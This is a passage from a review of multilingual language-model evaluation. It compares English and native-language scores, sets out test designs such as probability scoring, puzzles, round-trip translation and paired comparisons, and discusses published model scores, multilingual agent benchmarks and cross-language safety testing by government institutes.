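Three of the four commercial models did better in the original language even on neutral questions, such as mathematics and physics. For GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested in both studies, English was ahead on the neutral questions in all 13 languages in the first study, but by only 1.1 points on average across the 91 languages in this one. The direction of translation is a likely reason for the smaller lead, though this test also let the models reason before answering. Some of the English lead on tests translated from English may therefore come from the tests.

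On widely documented local facts, such as major historical events, the commercial models' gaps between the original language and English were within a point of those on neutral questions. On facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk customs, the original language gained a further 5 to 8 points. This supports a narrower version of the masked advantage, in which the local language helps most with facts that are unlikely to appear in a model's English training data. Translation may explain part of this gain, because the name of a folk dance is harder to translate than a physics problem, and people did not fully check the English versions.

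### English is not always the language models read best

The studies of local knowledge do not settle whether models at least understand English best. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, using 40 short scenarios that need no outside knowledge. One states that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the English originals into 11 other languages, and the models answered in one word. Forty native speakers of each language took the same test.

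| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94 | 92 | 91 | 95 |
| Italian | 89 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| Catalan | 92 | 87 | 77 | 94 |
| English | 82 | 91 | 75 | 94 |
| Greek | 72 | 66 | 63 | 94 |
| Japanese | 59 | 59 | 51 | 98 |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Catalan than in English, although far less text exists in Catalan. For Grok-3, English was level with the best languages. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into tokens may suit some languages better than others. Native speakers found the Spanish and English versions about equally easy, so the Spanish questions were probably not just simpler.

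The result is still narrow. The test has only 40 scenarios, so GPT-4o's 12-point gap between Spanish and English amounts to about five scenarios. Running each model 40 times makes its score on those scenarios more precise, but doesn't show that the same ranking would hold for other kinds of sentence. All three models are also well behind current ones.

English doesn't always produce the best reasoning either. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) compared attempts at a problem in several languages with the same number of attempts in English, which were either repeated runs or reworded questions. The number had to match because extra attempts alone give a model more chances to be right. The multilingual attempts had an advantage with as few as four tries, but majority voting and other common ways of choosing among the answers failed to capture it, so users would not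 necessarily benefit.

### How much of the English lead remains

Despite these exceptions, models still generally do better in English, particularly smaller models. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, 18 of the 20 open models did better in English even on questions that depend on the region. Translation into English also helps with many questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that it improved answers about globally known facts but was less effective for topics with a Wikipedia article in only one language.

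Asking a local question in the local language doesn't always work best. Afolabi and colleagues, for example, found low scores in Yorùbá on Nigerian statistics. Models may sometimes not know the fact in any language. Romanou and colleagues looked for local facts on which their models collectively did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6% of the local facts overall, but 34.2% of those from Ghana and 30.0% of those from Nigeria.

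Models can also learn much about a country through languages other than its own. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, despite performing poorly in Chinese and Hindi. Prompting in the local language helps less reliably with social norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that local-language prompts slightly reduced errors within each society. In a smaller test of four societies and four languages, these prompts made models distinguish more strongly between societies, but this improved the match with survey results for only two of the four models.

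For school mathematics, an English-answer score is usually a reasonable estimate of what a model can solve, but for local customs or little-known local facts it may be too low. These studies mostly changed the language of the whole prompt, so they don't show how much a model's score drops when the question stays in the local language and only the answer is in English. Keeping the original question should preserve clues about the country, but the model must still produce English words for local things and may recall less when answering in English. If the invented model A could also give some correct answers only in language L, its true total would be above the 72 it scored with English answers.

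## Test designs that separate task ability from writing ability

To find out how much weak writing lowers a model's score, a tester can reduce what the model has to write, or set a task that it can complete only by writing the language well. Either change also affects something else, such as how easily the model can guess or how much it has to read.

### Requesting the answer in English

The English-answer condition changes the least, and the difference between its score and the native score estimates how many points a model loses when its answers are written and graded in the tested language.

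This estimate is too high if asking for English also leads the model to reason in English, because some of the gain then comes from better reasoning. Where the reasoning trace is visible, the tester can check for this by recording its language in both conditions. The estimate is too low if the question is about a local food or custom that the model recalls less easily in English, or if the model answers in the tested language despite the request.

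The language of the instructions matters too. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, needed yes-or-no answers in English. In trials, instructions in the tested language produced more responses that its program couldn't read, so all the instructions were written in English. A tester comparing two answer languages can also use English instructions for both conditions. If one instruction is in Yorùbá and the other in English, the difference in scores also reflects how well the model follows instructions in Yorùbá.

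To avoid the problems with the Nigerian statistics, the tester should use questions that the model usually gets right in English and that can be answered in a word or short phrase. The tester should also accept an equally wide range of answers in both languages, because a longer list of accepted English answers could raise the English scores and look like a benefit of writing in English.

### Answer letters

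Asking for an option letter removes nearly all the writing but lets the model guess. Guessing makes the gap between languages look smaller than it is, because it adds more points where the model knows less. With k options, the usual correction is

share answered without guessing = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

In the four-option retrieval tests by Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, Gemma-2-9B scored 83.3% in English and 38.7% in Yorùbá, so it seemed to keep 46% of its English performance. After correcting for guessing, the scores were 77.7% and 18.3%, and the share fell to 24%. The correction formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, so a model that can rule out two of the options still gets some credit for knowledge it doesn't have.

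The difference between a model's score when it picks a lettered option and its score when it writes the answer reflects both its writing ability and the help it gets from seeing the options. The same difference in English shows roughly how much the options help.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* criticizes these tests for a different reason. It ranked six versions of open models, three with reasoning and three without. Their order on INCLUDE, the multiple-choice test of regional knowledge, was close to their order on an English exam (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the same order). Their orders on translated and English competition mathematics were even closer (0.94). The paper concludes that such tests measure knowledge and reasoning and are a poor guide to multilingual ability.

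A tester who wants to know what a model can work out is trying to measure knowledge and reasoning. The correlations also compare models with each other, so they don't show how much each model loses in Bengali or Yorùbá. But they are a good reason not to treat a higher letter score as progress in writing. The versions with reasoning did far better on both tests than the versions without it, but users often rated their answers no higher.

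### Probability scoring

Probability scoring, the method in most of MuBench's tests of open models, requires no writing at all. A program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of each candidate text, and the candidate with the highest total counts as the model's choice:

score of a text = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + …

This works even on base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. But the model can still lose a point if the right answer is written in awkward Telugu. Long candidate answers also tend to score lower unless the tester corrects for length, because each extra token adds a negative number to the total.

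*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compares four ways of testing the same grammatical knowledge in 101 languages. It uses 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model that guesses gets 50%.

In three of the methods, a program compared the probabilities of the two sentences. It presented them on their own, after an English sentence naming the language, or after a similar sentence in the tested language. In the fourth, the researchers asked the model in English which sentence was correct, and it had to answer 1 or 2. The results for models trained as chatbots were:

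| Accuracy (%), average over 101 languages | Sentence alone | After an English cue | After a cue in the tested language | Asked outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 79.7 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 82.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.1 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Average of six models | 78.3 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |

Llama did little better than guessing when asked, although its probabilities favoured the correct sentence 79% of the time. A tester who only asked would have concluded that it knew almost no grammar. Gemma 4's probability score on sentences alone fell from 85.6% before chatbot training to 76.1% after it, which was lower than its score when asked outright (84.4% before and 82.3% after). The researchers placed the sentences inside a chat format for the trained version, which may have made its probabilities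 less informative, so the drop doesn't prove that the model lost grammatical knowledge.

Chen and Jumelet conclude that a cue in the tested language brings out hidden knowledge in low-resource languages. Across all 101 languages, that cue raised the chatbots' scores by an average of 2.3 points, but an English cue raised them by 1.8. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model which language will follow, though that share could differ in the weakest languages.

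Chatbots did much worse in the 36 languages with the least text, averaging 62.5% on sentences alone, compared with 94.5% in the seven languages with the most text. The difference between methods is also harder to see when scores are low. In the seven languages with the most text, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 22.8 points higher by probability than when asked outright. In the 36 with the least, the difference was only 3.5 points, because its scores were close to 50%. All the sentence pairs test grammatical agreement, such as a singular verb with a singular subject, so the results may not carry over to factual questions.

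The same probability can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that return a probability for each answer option. For each model, they set a probability cutoff above which the English answers were 95% accurate. Tamil answers above the same cutoffs were 90% accurate.

### Puzzles with checkable answers

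Puzzles can demand a lot of reading and reasoning while keeping the answer short. *XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on five kinds of puzzle in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. In one, a merchant makes a long series of transactions, each multiplying the merchant's wealth by one number and adding another. The puzzle describes them in jumbled order, and the model has to find the final amount. In another, keys lead from room to room, and the model has to find where a sequence of keys leads. People and rooms have codes such as A1234, so the answer is a number, a code or a list of codes in a fixed format.

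The researchers wrote the rules and format instructions in English so trouble following them in Telugu wouldn't lower the score. A program builds the rest of each puzzle from a few sentence templates that native speakers checked, and it can make the puzzle as hard as the tester likes.

Being able to adjust the difficulty avoids the floor effect that spoiled the Nigerian results. On the easiest puzzles, the models got nearly everything right in every language, and on the hardest they got nearly everything wrong. Gaps appeared only in between, where a test with one fixed level of difficulty might miss them. The researchers fitted a curve of accuracy against difficulty for each language and reported the gap where the curves were furthest apart:

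largest gap = accuracy in English at c − accuracy in the other language at c

Here c is the difficulty at which the two differ most. A negative number means that the model did better in the other language.

| Largest gap with English (points) | Rooms and keys, Hindi | Rooms and keys, Telugu | Ranking players from match results, Telugu | Shortest path between people, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
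| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.4 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 | 31.5 | 20.7 | −5.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 22.6 | 42.6 | 4.3 | −25.5 |

Most gaps of less than 10 points are within the margin of error. The measure also uses the worst point on the curve, so it overstates the typical gap and tends to show a gap when there is only random variation.

Even so, some of these gaps are very large for a task that requires almost no writing. Most of the models also reasoned in English, so weak writing in Hindi or Telugu can't explain much of the gaps. To rule out faulty templates, Jain and colleagues translated some templates back into English, and two of the models did about as well on these as on the English originals. That leaves the difficulty of working with a long text in the other language, which may also take many more tokens. The researchers found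 no clear link between the size of the gaps and how long the models reasoned.

A model could solve these puzzles in Telugu and still write Telugu badly, so equal scores would not show equal ability. The long puzzles are also expensive to run. The researchers estimate that the full test cost about $2,100 for Gemini 3 Flash and $6,900 for GLM-5.1.

### Two copies that have to communicate

Measuring writing directly usually requires a grader who can read the language. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MuG-Eval*, avoid this by giving two copies of a model a joint task and checking only whether they complete it. The test has three tasks:

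- One copy knows a hidden word. The other asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions in the tested language, then picks the word from a list of 100.
- One copy has a passage, and the other has a question about it with four options. The copy with the question can ask up to ten yes-or-no questions in the tested language before choosing.
- One copy describes a short computer program in the tested language. The other rebuilds the program from that description, and automatic checks show whether it works.

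The replies to the yes-or-no questions are in English. A language detector checks that the questions and descriptions are in the tested language, and an attempt fails if they aren't. The researchers tested eight models in 30 languages, ten from each resource level.

| Tasks completed (%) | Hidden word, high-resource | Hidden word, low-resource | Passage, high-resource | Passage, low-resource | Program, high-resource | Program, low-resource |
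|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6 | 44.8 | 77.3 | 58.8 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.1 | 44.1 | 73.3 | 57.1 | 89.2 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.9 | 11.0 | 76.6 | 36.6 | 87.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 5.0 | 33.5 | 23.1 | 46.1 | 13.6 |

These models are old, but the results show how the tasks differ. The program task comes closest to testing writing, because the second copy sees only the description and the first line or so of the program. The passage task depends heavily on reading. Song and colleagues examined 160 of GPT-4o's conversations in English and Korean. In the hidden-word task, the copy asking the questions caused most failures, often because its questions ruled out too few words. In the passage task, most failures came from the copy that had to read the passage.

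MuG-Eval's scores correlate at 0.75 or more with those of three existing tests, which the researchers cite as support for their method. Two of these tests, Belebele and Global-MMLU, are multiple-choice and require no writing. The correlation may therefore reflect reading and general ability, and is weak evidence that MuG-Eval measures writing.

Two copies of one model can also share a mistake. If a model always confuses two Hausa words, one copy will write the wrong word and the other will read it as intended, so the pair succeeds with text that would mislead a Hausa speaker. Passing the description to a different, stronger model would expose some of these errors. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that a clumsy description earns as much credit as a good one if the task succeeds.

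### Translating out and back

In round-trip translation, a model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the result with the original, so the judge never has to read the other language.

Lost in Translation, the benchmark in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, has 200 texts, including scientific abstracts and slang. Each text is translated through eight chains of four languages. A judge model deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100.

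The main evidence for the method is that its ranking of models agrees closely with the ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. For this comparison, the models translated the texts into Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, one language at a time, and back. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with −0.09 for the translated mathematics and −0.26 for INCLUDE.

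The comparison covers only the same six versions of three models. The formula for a rank correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 1 − 12 ÷ 210, or 0.94, which is the closest agreement possible short of a perfect match. The paper puts the probability of a match this good by chance at 0.8%, but adding a few more models could change the correlation a lot. The seven languages all have plenty of text, so the result doesn't show that round trips predict what speakers of Hausa or Quechua would think.

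Scores fell sharply in low-resource languages. Gemma-4-31B passed 89.0% of the texts on the high-resource chains and 32.0% on the African and South American ones. GLM-5 with reasoning fell from 89.8% to 18.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from 81.3% to 1.0%. The chains exaggerate how badly a model does in each language, because every text goes through five translations. If each translation succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of the texts would survive. A chain also doesn't show where the meaning was lost. Gemma passed 60.0% of the texts on the African chain and 4.0% on the South American one, and the lower score could be due to Quechua, Guarani or both.

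Burkert and colleagues use one language at a time, with the same 100 English sentences for all 29 languages. On the harder half of the sentences, models averaged 0.89 in Portuguese, 0.31 in Guarani and 0.30 in Quechua, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of the amount of web text in a language. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having very little web text.

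They also checked the judges more thoroughly by having three professional linguists rate 300 of the round trips. The linguists' average ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of the three judge models. The correlation was almost the same for high- and low-resource languages, which supports having judges compare English with English.

Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate bad writing from bad reading. A good round trip can also hide a bad translation if the model makes matching errors in both directions. Lost in Translation includes an extra set of idioms and ambiguous sentences to address such problems, and models ranked in much the same order on it as on the main set. This suggests that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't show whether a Hausa speaker could understand the Hausa translations. Testers could check this by having speakers read a sample of the translations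 before the model turns them back into English.

A test of grammatical judgement cannot replace a test in which the model has to write. For *M-GATE*, linguists wrote 100 sentences per language, half containing an error, and chose ones that several models had misjudged. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 at finding the errors. On sentences not chosen for difficulty, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. GPT-5 family models were among the best translators but did poorly on the hard sentences. Across all models, the correlation between translating and finding errors was only 0.56.

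### Tests entirely in the tested language

A language-matched test uses the tested language for the questions, required answers, reference answers and grading. It comes closest to showing whether someone who asks in Yorùbá gets a correct answer in Yorùbá. If native speakers write the questions, the test can cover subjects that an English test would leave out, and its reference answers can include the words people actually use.

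A score on a language-matched test doesn't show why a model failed, so a tester couldn't distinguish the hypothetical models A and B without also running the English-answer condition.

Scores from separately written tests are also hard to compare across languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* points out that INCLUDE may test German with questions from a driving exam and French with questions on another subject. A difference between the two scores could then come from the subjects rather than the languages. Burkert and colleagues advise against comparing languages on their grammar task for a similar reason, although comparing models within one language is fine.

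### How the questions were translated

The quality of a test's translation from English can widen or narrow the gap. Du and colleagues showed this in November 2026 by giving their 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. The questions came from Belebele, a reading test, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

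| Average accuracy (%) | English | Human translation | Language model's translation | Share of the gap that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 | 77% |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 | 59% |

The models did better on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In Tamil, the gap on Belebele shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. These models only choose an option, so the whole effect comes from how easy the questions are to read and solve.

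Du and colleagues think the machine translations stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for models. If so, a test translated this way makes models look better at Tamil than they are. Alternatively, the human translations may contain mistakes, like the one in the MGSM problem about the price of glasses, that the language model avoided. The smaller gap would then be more accurate. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it used only one language model as the translator.

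The benefit doesn't seem to extend to all machine translation. Across the full set of tests, accuracy was 4.1 points below English on human translations, 5.3 points below on machine translations supplied with the original datasets, and 0.6 points below on the researchers' own translations by a language model. Because these figures cover different tasks and languages, they are weaker evidence than the direct comparison.

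Ungrammatical questions have the opposite effect. MLAMA, a widely used test of factual knowledge in 53 languages, inserts separately translated names into translated templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]". In Russian, the verb has to agree with the person's gender, but the template always uses the masculine form, even for women such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) replaced the templates with whole sentences translated by Google Translate. They then tested whether Llama-2-7B ranked the right ending above about 50 wrong ones.

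| Right ending ranked first (%) | Filled-in template | Whole sentence translated |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 |

In three of the four languages, bad grammar in the test led it to understate the model's factual knowledge. Scores did not improve in the fourth, Croatian. They generally rose in five other languages too, including Vietnamese and Indonesian, which don't inflect words as Russian does. Whole-sentence translation also corrects poor word choices, which may explain those gains. The results come from one 2023 model, and newer models may handle clumsy sentences better.

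Translation quality matters less in a comparison of English and native-language answers, because both conditions use the same questions. It still has some effect, since an incomprehensible question can't reveal a difference in writing ability.

### A paired comparison with invented numbers

The most precise way to measure how much writing in the required language lowers a model's score is to ask every question twice, changing only the answer language, and compare the results question by question. For example, a tester with 400 questions in Yorùbá could ask for answers in Yorùbá in one run and in English in the other. The order of the runs doesn't matter as long as the model has no access to its earlier answers.

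| Invented counts, 400 Yorùbá questions | Yorùbá answer right | Yorùbá answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **English answer right** | 180 | 60 |
| **English answer wrong** | 12 | 148 |

The model gets 240 questions right in English (60%) and 192 in Yorùbá (48%). Only the 60 questions that it gets right solely in English and the 12 that it gets right solely in Yorùbá affect the difference. Call these b and c, and call the total number of questions n. Then

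difference = (b − c) ÷ n = (60 − 12) ÷ 400 = 12 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(72 − 5.76) ÷ 400 ≈ 2.03 points

95% interval = 12 ± 1.96 × 2.03 ≈ 8 to 16 points

If the tester had used a different set of 400 questions for each run, the same scores would give an interval of about 5 to 19 points. Pairing makes the result more precise because it removes the differences in difficulty between the two sets.

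The two counts also show gains and losses that offset each other in the averages. Chen and Jumelet used the same arithmetic to compare Gemma 4 31B before and after its chatbot training. The model lost 14.5% of the sentence pairs they tested and gained 2.9%, a net loss of 11.6 points. Losing 11.6% and gaining none would have produced the same net figure.

Some of the 60 questions may be cases of language confusion, so it would be a mistake to report them all as answers hidden by weak writing. Suppose that in the Yorùbá run the model answered 18 of them correctly but in English, without attempting to write the answers in Yorùbá. Counting those 18 as correct in content reduces the difference from 12 points to 7.5.

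Others may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. On the hard grammar sentences in *M-GATE*, the best and worst of three identical runs typically differed by 22 points within a language. That is an extreme case, because the linguists had chosen sentences that confuse models. Chance changes go in both directions, so they inflate both the 60 and the 12 but mostly cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Repeating each run shows roughly how many such changes to expect.

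The request for English may also have an effect of its own, for example by moving the model's reasoning into English. To estimate this, the tester can repeat both runs with the same questions in a language that the model writes well, such as German. Suppose that 20 questions are right only with English answers and 12 only with German ones. The difference is 2 points, with an interval of about −1 to 5. Since the model writes German well, these 2 points probably come from the instruction or from chance. Subtracting them leaves

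12 − 2 = 10 points

The uncertainty in the German result widens the interval to about 5 to 15 points if the errors in the two languages are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because the questions are the same in both. Repeatedly drawing random samples of the 400 questions and recalculating the whole subtraction each time gives a more reliable interval.

The subtraction assumes that the instruction has the same effect in German and Yorùbá. If reasoning in English helps more with Yorùbá questions, the 10 points are still too high an estimate of how much writing in Yorùbá lowers the score. Keeping the reasoning trace in English in all four runs would remove much of this problem. The 10 points also include any grading errors that affect Yorùbá more than English. The tester can look for these errors by having Yorùbá speakers check the 60 answers marked wrong.

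### Choosing a design

The right test depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Evaluation question | Design | Scores to report |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model work out the answer to a question asked in this language? | English-answer condition | Accuracy, share of answers actually in English, accuracy on the same questions in English |
| How many points does writing in the language cost? | Paired comparison, repeated in a high-resource language | Both counts of questions that changed, difference with its interval, result after subtracting the control |
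| How much does misreading cost? | Questions with and without a correct English translation, answered by letter or number | Accuracy in each condition, corrected for guessing |
| Can the model reason over long texts in the language? | Puzzles at many levels of difficulty | Accuracy at each level, largest gap with its margin of error |
| Does the model know the grammar, even if it can't explain it? | Probability scoring of sentence pairs | Accuracy with and without a cue, accuracy when asked outright, chance level |
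| Can the model get a meaning across in the language? | Communication task or single-language round trip | Success rate, speakers' ratings of a sample of the text |
| How often does a speaker get a usable answer? | Language-matched test written by native speakers | Joint accuracy, content accuracy, refusals and answers cut short |

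## What published model scores and safety tests show about other languages

Companies choosing a model for customers in Kenya or Nigeria will probably look at the scores its developer publishes, since few will run a paired comparison of their own. Governments and developers use separate safety tests to judge a model's risks. For both kinds of result, it matters which language the model had to read and which it had to write.

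### Anthropic's scores for Swahili and Yorùbá

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guidance page for software developers, gives scores for the company's current models on Global-MMLU, the translated exam questions that Qi, Fernández and Bisazza used. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English. The Chinese edition of the page, *多語言支援*, has an older table for earlier models.

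| Score as % of the model's English score | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (older table) | 96.4 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (older table) | 98.2 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older table) | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
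| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The two tables aren't directly comparable because Anthropic used a different translation of the same English exam for the older one, which professional translators had put into 14 languages. Du and colleagues found that a new translation alone could remove most of a gap, so some of Haiku's rise from 52.7% to 87.0% in Yorùbá may come from the change in translation. Comparing models within the new table is safer because they answered the same questions. In Yorùbá, Haiku 5.5 falls 13% short of its English score and Fable 5.2 only 1.5% short, so the strongest model reads Yorùbá exam questions almost as well as English ones.

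Guessing makes the weaker results look better than they are. Anthropic doesn't give the English scores on these pages. If each model got 85% of these four-option questions right in English, correcting for guessing would lower Haiku 4.5's figure for Yorùbá from 53% to 33% and Haiku 5.5's from 87% to 82%, while Fable 5.2's would hardly change.

The scores also leave out questions that safety filters blocked or that a model did not answer. These make up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score, slightly more than Fable 5.2's whole shortfall in Yorùbá. In the worst case, if Fable 5.2 left 1.7% of the Yorùbá questions unanswered and none of the English ones, counting them as wrong would lower its Yorùbá score from 98.5% to 96.8%.

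The table can't show how well any of these models writes Yorùbá, because each exam answer is only a letter and the model doesn't have to reason in Yorùbá to choose it. A nurse who asks about a drug's side effects needs several correct sentences. Anthropic advises developers to name the language they want in their instructions, and to ask for idiomatic speech if they want more fluent text. Both are sensible precautions, but the table doesn't measure the language confusion or clumsy writing they are meant to prevent.

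### What OpenAI and Google report

Comparable figures from other developers are harder to find. In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, its report on the model's capabilities and risks, contains no multilingual results. For a newer model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its tests of resistance to misuse by type of risk, such as biology, violence and cybersecurity, rather than by language.

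Google's reporting of multilingual tests seems to vary. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists multilingual performance among the areas tested. The corresponding list in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* covers reasoning, coding, agents, images and long texts, but not languages. That list is not exhaustive, so Google may still have run multilingual tests. Both models are older than Gemini 4.

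### Agents that work in the user's language

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software, such as by searching a calendar and then sending an email. Caciolai and colleagues at Meta tested seven agents on a simulated phone in English and ten other languages: Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Mandarin and Japanese. In one task, the agent has to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and email a broker. A program compares the agent's actions with the expected ones, and a judge model checks any text the agent wrote.

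The researchers had Gemma 4 31B translate the requests, the contents of the phone's apps and the expected messages. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts (%) | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
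| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Claude Opus 4.7 kept 89% of its English score. In Anthropic's tables, which cover nine of these ten languages, the older Opus 4.1 kept at least 96.8% in each, and the newer Opus 5.5 kept at least 99.1%. A multiple-choice score close to the English one therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will work almost as well as it does in English.

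Only some of an agent's work involves writing the user's language:

| Part of the work | Language involved | Step it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request, emails and calendar entries | The user's | Comprehension |
| Planning and choosing tools | Whichever the model reasons in | Task solving |
| Operating the apps | Mostly codes, dates and names copied from the apps | Task solving, with little writing |
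| Writing messages and the final reply | The user's | Production |

For three of the agents, the researchers recorded the first check that each failed attempt did not pass. Between 51% and 62% of the additional failures outside English came from taking the wrong number of actions, such as deleting two contacts instead of none, which weak writing is unlikely to cause. Another 32% to 37% came from messages and replies that the judge rejected, which is where weak writing would show up. Mistakes in quantities and categories, such as inviting the wrong people to a meeting, hardly increased.

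The figure of about a third is only a rough guide to the part that production plays. A message can be well written and still contain the wrong information because the agent misread an email. The judge also made mistakes, such as rejecting one Spanish answer for misspelling a name as "Dupon" when the agent had correctly written "Dupont". But the count may also have missed bad writing in attempts that failed an earlier check.

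### How much of the agents' gap comes from translation

Some requests changed meaning in translation. One asked for events whose titles began with "Research", but the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions used a word for job titles, so the agent searched by job title and found nothing. Another asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US" when the user had two. In English, the singular is a clue that something is wrong, and Claude asked which contact the user meant. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, which don't have to mark the singular, Claude deleted both.

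Caciolai and colleagues had a language model compare Claude's failed attempts in other languages with successful English ones to estimate what caused the additional failures. Five people checked 140 of its verdicts and agreed with 128. The researchers attribute 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation defects and 10% to grading, and conclude that the gap comes mostly from the model.

That division counts individual failed attempts, but a task lowers the score in the table only if all three attempts fail. Among tasks that Claude could do in English but failed all three times in translation, translation defects caused 59% of the failures and the agent only 33%. By that measure, Claude's own failures would account for only about 3 points of its 9.1-point gap. The conclusion that the model is mostly at fault therefore fits the individual attempts but not the gap in scores. The researchers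 made this estimate only for Claude.

The paper also reports that the gap does not close as models grow. In the Qwen3.5 family, it widened from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 12.7 for the largest. But the smallest model solved so few tasks in English that its score could not fall by much. Based on the paper's averages, the smallest model scored about 55% as high in the other languages as in English, and the largest about 60%, so the proportional loss was only slightly smaller for the largest model.

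Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, came closer to removing the need to write in the tested language. They translated only the user's instructions into 11 languages and left the documents, code and tools in English. The agents could work in English, and the expected answers were the same in every language. The agents still performed worse outside English, and the drop was larger on tasks where translated text made up a larger share of the input. Because the agents had little need to write in the user's language, most of the drop probably came from difficulty reading it. Bad translations may explain some of the drop, since native speakers judged about 6% of the translations they checked to be unanswerable.

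All the languages in these two tests have more text available than Yorùbá, so an agent's performance might drop much more at the last step if it had to write a long email in Yorùbá.

### How government institutes tested safety across languages

Safety tests need good translations and reliable graders as much as capability tests do. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes safety tests of two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia ran the tests, using prompts that covered five categories of risk, including privacy and violent crime.

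The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, using both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Cantonese took a lot of work because the translation program kept switching to Mandarin. Even a correct translation could be a poor test in a different country. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada, where the annotators of the Cantonese responses were based.

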